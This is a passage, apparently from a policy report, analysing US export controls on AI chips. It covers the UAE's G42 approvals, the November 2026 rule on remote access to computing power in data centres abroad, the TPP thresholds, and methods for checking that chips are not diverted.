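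Even with the framework in place, exporters needed licences from BIS to ship chips. That autumn the first licences went to American companies operating in the UAE. Microsoft said its licences covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Starting with American operators was a cautious choice, because if Microsoft breaks a licence condition in Abu Dhabi, the US government can fine it in America without help from the Emirati police.

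In November 2025, the US government gave G42 its own approval for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. It approved the same amount for Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Each allowance was about the size of Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia, which at that time would normally have needed no licence.

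G42 said it would keep the chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls for American hardware. In February 2026 it announced a further "assurance framework". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. He said G42 had also agreed to build a shared display that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to its clusters.

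If the framework works as Helberg described, American officials would know far more about G42's chips than about most others abroad. But G42 had announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the framework, and Helberg called it a voluntary pilot. G42, the company being inspected, would also build the display. The display's value depends on whether officials can see the underlying records and visit the machines, or only see what G42 chooses to show.

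### The rule of July 2026

The US government replaced much of this licensing on 10 July 2026. The EAR sort countries into groups, and BIS moved the UAE into A:5, the group for close partners. The UAE had been in D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for those that raise concerns about missiles. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, compares the UAE's new treatment to that of European countries, South Korea and India. The UAE had previously shared a group with China and Yemen.

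Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS mostly widened the exceptions to its licence requirements for the UAE and left the requirements in place. This corrects some press coverage, which described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as now licence-free. For instance, an exporter can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-capable drone at an Emirati trade fair. The most valuable exception is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters ship many sensitive goods, including some military ones, without applying for a licence for each sale. In the UAE, it covers only recipients that BIS has approved.

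AI chips needed separate treatment. On paper the United States then required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with Chinese or similar parents. Taking the UAE out of D:4 would therefore have opened the country to almost any buyer. BIS prevented this by announcing that it would go on enforcing the requirement there, with exceptions for a list of approved recipients. The text in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) leads to these results:

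| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA for other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to "favorably review" | No |
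| Everyone else | Licence, unless BIS adds the company to the list | No |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list. This stops G42 from buying chips for an unapproved neighbour. BIS also excluded state-owned companies and government contractors, so an Emirati ministry cannot buy chips for them. But the purchaser and any intermediary need not be on the list, so a distributor that BIS has never examined can handle the chips as long as they are going to an approved company. This gap seems surprising given the diversion that suppliers have suffered elsewhere, though G42 would presumably notice if its chips did not arrive.

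Approval also does not override the separate American controls on dangerous end uses and end users. G42 still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because the worldwide data-centre rule of November 2026 is one of these controls.

The biggest change was that the July rule sets no maximum number of chips, whereas G42's approval in November 2025 was limited to 35,000. The rule also adds no reporting duties for G42. Conditions on earlier licences may still apply to the chips delivered under them, and the governments may have private understandings about the rest. Under the published rule, the US government still controls who receives the chips, and it keeps the general end-use controls and, for G42 and Core42, an expiry date.

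#### What happens on 6 April 2027

The expiry date applies to the two Emirati companies' access to AI chips. The UAE's place in A:5 and the approval of the eight American companies have no end date. Even if G42 lost its status, Microsoft or OpenAI could keep equipping data centres in Abu Dhabi.

BIS words the deadline differently in the rule's introduction and in the regulation itself. In the introduction, it states that the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. Under the regulation, their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the text does not mention American ownership. Only the regulation binds exporters, so if G42 became an American company in March and BIS did nothing, its status would apparently still lapse.

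The commerce secretary should decide on a company's application for approval within 30 days, and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. G42 and Core42 should apply by the beginning of March if they want an answer in time, or earlier if they doubt that the officials will meet the deadline.

The rule does not require G42 to return chips it has already received. If its status lapses, it will need a licence only for new ones. It also has nearly nine months to buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, which weakens the deadline. Adding a volume limit to the expiry date would have strengthened the US government's position by preventing G42 from stocking up before the renewal.

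#### What "US company" could mean

American export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether to take it seriously. BIS did not define the term. There are at least four ways to read it:

- G42 could incorporate in an American state. This would be cheap and quick, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control the company.
- It could move its headquarters to the United States. American chip controls usually look at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so BIS had a familiar phrase available and chose not to use it.
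- It could sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to do this, according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed for the report in Hindustan Times. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about such a sale, without naming a buyer.
- It could put its most sensitive business under American control, with a separate board, and leave the rest as it is.

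A sale to one of the eight approved American companies would have the clearest legal effect. Each company's approval covers its subsidiaries, so if Microsoft bought enough of G42 to make it a subsidiary, G42 should be able to receive chips under Microsoft's approval. A sale to a group of American investors might satisfy the phrase in the introduction, but G42 would still have to wait for a notice from BIS.

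Lawyers have difficulty with the requirement partly because it doesn't match any obvious security problem. An American owner would be easier to sue or prosecute, but the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, possibly with the same staff and customers. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export controls lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know what else the two governments have agreed or how those agreements are linked. The US government may want leverage in other talks, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. It may just want a date on which to reconsider.

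#### Saudi Arabia still has a licence

Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42, but no equivalent of the July rule followed. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the US government could revoke the Saudi licence for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral".

Park thinks defence ties and compliance explain some of the difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India, and a BIS export control officer works there with the local authorities. It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia's Humain has anything similar. Links to China do not clearly explain the difference, since Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

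G42's advantage over Humain is that it can buy without a limit, but only while its status lasts. BIS could amend the list at any time, and G42's entry expires automatically.

### The rule of November 2026

The law firm Holland & Knight describes the November rule as imposing a "new" licence requirement on advanced chips for the UAE, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Exporters already needed a licence to supply anyone else in the country, so the rule did not reverse what BIS decided in July. The requirement is probably called new because its legal basis changed. In July BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement to keep controls on the most advanced chips for the UAE. In November it abolished that requirement, so it had to write a separate one for the UAE to keep the controls in place.

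BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a high risk of diversion, but not the UAE. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the same five countries. The two rules are therefore consistent. In the UAE, only approved recipients can still get chips without a licence.

In the five countries, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a licence if the exporter files reports. In the UAE, according to Holland & Knight, the recipient has to be on the approved list. An American cloud company outside the eight could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Abu Dhabi, although the UAE is supposed to be the more trusted country. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would become exempt in Malaysia but would still depend on BIS's list in the UAE.

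The November rule also lets the United States use the UAE's higher status as leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed a downgrade in the American export control system among the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE now has more to lose from a downgrade than it did in D:4, and a downgrade would also affect its defence and energy purchases.

### The draft terms for every country

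In March 2026, press reports described a draft that would have applied similar bargains worldwide. It would have treated shipments of up to about 1,000 chips most leniently. Larger shipments could have come with conditions such as inspections by American officials, and for 200,000 chips or more, the US government might have required investment in American data centres.

The Emirati agreements resemble the top step of this draft. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200,000 chips would use 0.4 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's original 35,000 chips would have fallen in the middle step.

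BIS did not adopt these steps in November. The main changes listed in the rule's summary concern where chips go, remote use by Chinese companies, and chip manufacturing. The rule's threshold measures how much computing power a data centre provides to those companies, regardless of how many chips the host country has bought. There is also no general duty to invest in the United States. The US government still negotiates reciprocal investment with individual countries, which gives it more room to bargain but makes it harder for the next country to know how much it will be expected to invest.

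### Arguments over the bargain

Supporters argue that a country with a standing relationship with the United States is easier to watch than one that buys through resellers. The UAE hosts a BIS officer, and G42 has promised to track its chips. Helberg also told Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about certain transactions involving China. Without the prospect of more chips, G42 would have had less reason to give up Huawei. American companies also gain sales, and analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal thought the wider access could be worth billions of dollars. Nvidia and Microsoft had opposed the Biden administration's stricter rules, arguing that customers who were refused chips would turn to China.

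The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026, and BIS cited its help when it explained the July rule. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied in the report carried by Hindustan Times that being a good partner against Iran does not show an ability to keep a data centre secure. Others worry about placing so much computing power outside the United States at all, and Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf have made that concern more concrete. The Commerce Department pointed to the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and maintained that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

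Sobolik's objection matters for control as well as for fairness. If G42 gets chips because it protects them, it has a reason to keep protecting them. But if it gets them because the UAE sent aircraft against Iran, a lapse in security may have little effect on its supply, while a quarrel over oil or military bases could reduce it greatly. G42 then cannot tell which conduct its supply depends on.

Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for a 49 per cent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. MGX used a World Liberty digital currency for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report carried by another site. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the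 commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it smelled like a possible "pay-to-play scheme".

The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed Emirati chips with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. The public evidence consists of payments and their timing, and does not show that anyone traded chips for an investment. The war is another plausible reason for the July decision, since Emirati officials had lobbied for years and were better received after their country joined the fighting. But that explanation supports the other criticism, that the chips were a reward for something unrelated to chip security. Even if unfounded, the suspicion makes the agreement less durable, because a later Congress or president may want to undo it. When the November rule appeared,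 Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight.

### How much autonomy Abu Dhabi gains

The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, presented the July rule as a continuation of decades of cooperation. Emirati officials had asked for the higher status and cited India as a precedent. They do not seem to regard reliance on American chips as a surrender in itself.

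Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, gives the fullest argument for this view in EnterpriseAM. He sees sovereignty as a matter of degree. The Gulf has energy and money, and it can use open models. By becoming part of the computing network that American companies depend on, it makes itself harder to cut off. Core42 is also expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The US government could threaten these investments, but American companies would then have a reason to object.

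The weakness in this argument is that the UAE cannot yet replace the chips it would lose in a cut-off, although it can make a cut-off damaging for the United States. Almost all the chips come from one American company, and its main American competitors need the same export approvals.

Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's present status without restructuring the company. It has a strong commercial reason to do so, because G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI, computing power that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use while keeping legal and political control over their data. American police with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch. If the US government insists on American ownership, G42 will be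 easier to control but less useful to customers who chose it because it wasn't American.

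## Limiting who may rent computing power abroad

ByteDance could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not buy, because US law long restricted the sale of these chips but not their rental. BIS tried to close that gap with its November 2026 rule.

### How the gap opened

In 2009, BIS issued an opinion that cloud computing services fall outside the EAR because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The United States had no special controls on AI chips then. After it began restricting their sale to China in October 2022, the opinion became valuable to Chinese companies because, under it, they could still rent computing power if they found a willing provider.

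In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to chips exported anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy them. The rule did not state whether a Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to the subsidiary, and much of the industry assumed that it could. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Import figures can't show how many of those chips Chinese companies rented, because American cloud companies also built data centres in the region and smugglers took some of the chips.

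Individual deals are better evidence. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Aivres, the server maker in the Malaysian plan, had sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had already lined up INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, as a customer. ByteDance's deals with Aolani in Malaysia followed the same pattern, and apparently none of these companies needed to smuggle anything.

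### What the rule of November 2026 requires

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. Its centre is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Under this section, anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if two things are true:

- The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than twenty such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rest of this section calls these companies restricted companies.
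- The sender knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

The exceptions that let exporters ship many other goods without a licence do not apply here. BIS will decide applications case by case, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes to mean that BIS is open to granting some.

The section also applies after delivery, because BIS counts a change of end use as a transfer. Whoever holds the chips is responsible, even if they had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer of this.

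The rule applies to American cloud companies' data centres abroad, but not to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips there. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, but the same rental in Malaysia or Germany would trigger it. The difference makes some sense for keeping control, because American courts and police have authority over a data centre in Virginia. It fits less well with the stated aim of keeping computing power from Chinese developers.

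#### A second licence for five countries

The other main change is the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Officials will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS. That gives the five governments a reason to help, but it also makes a Malaysian company's application, for example, depend partly on its government's conduct.

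According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American companies are exempt from this second licence, but the exporter has to send BIS a monthly report. The report names the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and gives the product, quantity and TPP. These reports should give BIS a running list of which American companies have which chips in Malaysia, but they don't list the customers who later rent the chips.

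### How many chips make 12 million

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. A data centre can therefore let restricted companies use at most 757 H100s under the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The B300 is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic, but it does about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second. BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, so the B300's TPP is about 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. The table uses the National Law Review's TPP figures.

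| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

By this measure the chips in Jakarta have a combined TPP of about 83 million, seven times the threshold. Aolani's planned cluster would have nearly 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 333 B200s, roughly the new limit, need about 0.7 megawatts, less than a tenth of that.

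A cluster just under the limit is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 757 H100s, the same training would take about five months. But a model that needs 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled weights, would take more than ten years on that cluster, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. On Aolani's 36,000 B200s, it would take about five weeks. The threshold should therefore allow ordinary commercial work and the training of models somewhat behind the best, while requiring a licence for the largest training runs.

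Because TPP measures speed, the threshold depends on how much hardware a customer can use, not how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 700 H100s all year gets far more computing done than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but the data centre would need a licence only for the second.

### Whose computing counts

A Chinese company could get around a limit on Chinese customers by using another company as an intermediary. BIS tried to prevent this by covering computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. In the introduction to the rule, it explains that a data centre provides computing power "for" a restricted company if the data centre's direct customer trains models for that company, helps to train them, or supplies it with models. Renting computing power to a Singapore start-up that trains a model for a Chinese carmaker therefore counts as providing it for the carmaker,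 even if the start-up has no Chinese owner.

The last of these categories could be very wide. Many software companies sell access to a model, and some have a Chinese customer. A data centre operator would have to find out whether its customers have Chinese customers, and then decide how much of the computing to count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to amend their contracts to get this information, and their customers may have to do the same with their own customers.

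Another way around the limit would be to spread the chips over several buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites connected so that they can share work and operate as one. The link can be digital, so two sites in different countries can count together. But the rule seems to let five unconnected operators each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 3,500 chips. The company would have trouble training one large model on them, since chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but it could train five smaller ones or serve a great many users. If it connected the sites itself, BIS might argue that they had become linked, although the operators might not know about the connection.

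The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses the next video or suggests a product. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively for such recommendations, and the supplier must report the arrangement. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so it might apply to TikTok's video feed but not to ByteDance's chatbot. Because both can run on the same chips, an operator that knows only how many servers it has rented out cannot tell when a customer switches from one to the other.

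It is also unclear how long the exemption lasts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the introduction to the regulation lets data centres continue serving recommender systems for 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulation's text contains a lasting exemption. The text should prevail over the introduction, but Katten advises companies to confirm this before relying on the exemption.

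### What happens when a data centre will not answer

Rules that depend on what a seller knows usually give it some reason not to ask questions. BIS has tried to reverse this incentive. A chip supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies or persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can then resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or abandon the sale.

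The presumption puts pressure on the operator through companies it needs. BIS has no inspectors in most data centres, but Dell and Supermicro can refuse to deliver more servers until the operator answers their questions. Even an honest operator may be unable to answer. An analyst told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers. A supplier may also accept a weak answer because it wants the sale, and its checks can't be more reliable than the records they are based on.

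### A Malaysian operator works through the rule

Suppose that a Malaysian-owned company runs 4,000 H100s in one data centre in Johor, and rents all of them out.

| Customer | H100s | Combined TPP | Does it count towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian banks, universities and other local customers | 2,500 | 39.6 million | No, unless they work for restricted companies |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | 600 | 9.5 million | Not if the exemption applies |
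| Chinese chatbot developer | 500 | 7.9 million | Yes |
| Singapore start-up training a model for a Chinese carmaker | 400 | 6.3 million | Yes |

The chatbot developer and the start-up are each under the limit, but together they use 14.2 million TPP, which is over it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find the rule unclear on whether an operator must add up the use of separate restricted customers. The words "companies" and "aggregate" suggest it should. If the exemption for the online shop also fails, the total is 23.7 million.

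The operator provided these services before the rule appeared, so the 90-day deadline applies. To continue, it must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. BIS applies this deadline to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, without defining the phrase. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it may be reasonable to read the phrase as more than 12 million TPP. Nobody yet knows what happens to an operator that applies in December and is still waiting for a decision at the deadline.

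A cheaper solution is for the operator to take back 143 of the 900 chips that the chatbot developer and the start-up use, which leaves them with 757. It could rent those 143 to a local customer. This works only if the online shop's exemption holds, and if the operator's contracts let it reduce the service. Katten recommends that new contracts forbid resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend and terminate. An older contract may contain none of these terms, and a Malaysian court could then order the operator to pay damages for obeying an American rule.

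Next, the chatbot developer asks to replace its 500 H100s with 250 B300s. It would have half as many chips, but their combined TPP would be 13.5 million, which is over the limit even without counting the operator's other customers. If the operator had the B300s and agreed to the swap, BIS would consider this an unlicensed transfer.

To buy the B300s, the operator needs a destination licence for Malaysia, whatever its customers do. Its supplier will also ask for the customer checks under § 744.24. If the operator belonged to an American company, it would not need the destination licence, but it would still face the same questions about the chatbot developer.

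BIS also now reads its 2023 rule to cover chips in any data centre where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. This test has no minimum size, so a Chinese customer renting 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre would meet it while using less than a tenth of the new threshold. The Johor operator is below the limit for now, since its three customers with Chinese connections together use 37.5 per cent of the chips. Nvidia has told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business, which looks like an attempt to stay below the same limit, although the rule measures total computing power rather than new business.

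### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader attempt to control computing power abroad that the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before it left office. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, could expect refusal. Most other countries, including Malaysia, faced national limits of around 50,000 H100s over three years, with more allowed for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. A buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the national limit.

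The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in place for another eighteen months.

WilmerHale notes that the new threshold is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million, but the two figures apply to different things. The old allowance was for small purchases by ordinary buyers outside the embargoed countries, while the new threshold limits service to restricted companies. A Malaysian bank can therefore use as many chips as its data centre can get.

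The repeal removed the three groups, the allowance for small buyers, the approval scheme for data centres and the control on closed model weights. BIS kept its worldwide claim to control chips that foreigners make with American technology. Without that claim, much of the new rule would not apply to chips made in Taiwan.

The United States now regulates the use of the machines but has no general licence requirement for the weights of models trained on them. A Chinese developer that copies a finished model to China before the February deadline will keep it. To control the weights, BIS has to add a condition to the data centre's licence, as it did with sales of the H200 to China.

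### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer does not obviously fit any of these. BIS seemed to think it needed a new law, since it had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access to chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. At last report the Senate had not passed it, and the bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

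BIS then issued the rule under the existing law. It announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale read this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

The legal argument is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others:

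- For new shipments, BIS can argue that it is controlling the export of a chip according to how someone will use it. It has done this for decades with goods that could help to make missiles or chemical weapons.
- For a new customer on old chips, it can point to the EAR's own definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change of end use. The objection is that this turns a service contract between two foreign companies into a transfer of goods, and contradicts the 2009 opinion.
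- For services that began before the rule and have not changed since, it is hard to find any transfer at all. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The stated penalty is also only "future export restrictions", and BIS may have chosen it because it can refuse new chips more safely than it can fine a company for continuing an old contract.

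The dispute over the 2023 rule may be more expensive. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS maintains that the words "for an entity" always covered a restricted company that was a data centre's main remote user. It encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion could argue that it had no fair warning, especially since BIS was asking Congress for the power it now claims it always had. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

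A court may not settle these questions soon. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations, so the most likely test case is one in which BIS tries to punish a company and the company fights back. Few operators would want to fight BIS while waiting for Nvidia's next chip. Enacting the bill would remove most of the doubt about future conduct. The House vote suggests wide support for the policy, though opponents can also cite it as evidence that Congress thought BIS lacked the power.

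### Objections from operators and host governments

Malaysia's government has mostly complained about having to carry out a US rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that on 18 November Johari, the trade minister, was still seeking clarification about the licences and about services that operators provide to third parties. His ministry had to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, and he wanted the United States to vet the buyers itself.

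The new destination licence partly does what he asked, because American officials will now examine Malaysian buyers before the chips leave. They will be less able to examine the buyers' customers, who may change every month. Only the operator sees those customers, and Malaysia has so far had no law requiring operators to share what they know. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027, so Malaysian officials will probably have to rely on voluntary answers until after the February deadline.

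The economic objection depends on how long the disruption lasts. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst case from the Malaysian bank CIMB in which data centres lose six months of operation, builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, and Malaysia's growth in 2027 is 0.19 percentage points lower. That is small for an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but the losses would fall on a few companies and their banks. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

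Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, partly answered this objection himself. He told Bloomberg that most of the large cloud companies in Malaysia are Western and mainly use their data centres for their own needs, and that his government would comply with the rule. But under the rule, an American company in Johor can get chips by filing a monthly report, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. This has a purpose, because BIS is worried about diversion and can punish an American parent company at home. Still, a Malaysian firm that loses a customer because of the wait will see the distinction as protection for American cloud companies. The American companies' advantage may not last, since President Trump has spoken of restricting the data centres they run abroad.

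Operators also object that they cannot comply with terms BIS has not defined. They can ask for definitions during the comment period, which runs until mid-January, but the rule is already in force and the licence deadline is only about a month after the period ends. A small operator may find it easier to drop every Chinese customer than to assess each one, even if BIS would have allowed most of the business. BIS could prevent some of this by publishing answers to common questions before February.

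Another argument against the rule is that it gives up some control. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia stay in a building where the operator can disconnect them and the United States has some influence. If the company instead buys smuggled or Chinese chips, the supplier can't disconnect them. Nvidia saw offshore clouds as an intended outlet under the old rules. The argument is weak for a developer that needs the chips only until it has a finished model to copy. For a company that uses rented chips to serve customers every day, disconnection is a real threat. A limited-term licence would let the United States keep that threat without banning the service.

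## Checking where chips are, who uses them and for what

A licence can forbid resale, name the customer and rule out military work, but BIS cannot tell from Washington whether those terms are being followed. It needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and what for, and evidence on one of these points often doesn't settle the other two. An inspector who counts 4,000 H100s at the approved site in Johor cannot tell from the count whether a company in Shanghai is renting them. A supplier that has confirmed its customer is a real Malaysian bank still does not know whether the bank has kept the chips.

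Avellar and Grunewald sort the available methods by whether they check where chips are, who uses them or what they are used for, and include only those that could be introduced within about a year. BIS could do the checking itself or leave it to exporters or to outside auditors it accredits, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rely heavily on private companies because BIS is small. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal 2027, less than a fifth of the reported price of Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia.

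### Papers, visits and cameras

The cheapest way to look for missing chips is to trace them through their paperwork. An auditor follows a random sample of chips through the licence, customs filing, invoice, carrier's records and warehouse log, checking that names and quantities agree. BIS, an outside auditor or the exporter's own staff can do this from a desk, and software could read most of the documents. The method works for an American company's direct sales, but much less well once a foreign reseller owns the chips. Smugglers also forge papers, so Avellar and Grunewald expect it to catch only fairly unsophisticated smugglers.

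On a site visit, someone from BIS or an accredited auditor counts the chips in the data centre and compares a random sample of serial numbers with a list. Visits take staff, travel and usually the host state's consent, so BIS has to reserve them for large or suspicious shipments. The inspector also needs an accurate list. BIS can add up the chips it has allowed a company to receive over the years, but that total may differ from the number that should be in one building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although it has required them from data centres it approved in advance.

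An inspection can also fail when the list is accurate. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Prosecutors value the servers at about $2.5 billion. They allege that the real servers were already in China when inspectors visited, and that the conspirators showed the inspectors dummy servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The indictment does not prove these allegations.

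If the account is right, the inspectors saw stickers but did not establish where the chips were. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether machines work. A stronger check is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. A dummy has no such key, so it would fail the check. Attestation takes longer than reading a sticker, so inspectors might use it on only some of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, but that seems right only for visits with these stricter checks. Their ratings are judgements and were not based on tests.

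Auditors can inspect a site by video instead of travelling to it. The operator can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Nuclear inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades, in housings that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and United Nations inspectors watched missile-engine test stands in Iraq remotely. But the operator controls the building and the connection, so it could send false video, and AI-generated video makes this easier. An auditor can make it harder by asking for unexpected actions or by requiring cameras that sign their footage cryptographically.

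In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared, and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Chip inspectors have the same problem, because a camera in Johor can show that chips have stayed there but can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

### Asking for a chip back

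Under one proposal, BIS could also pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. With so little time, an owner who had sent the chip to China should have trouble getting it back.

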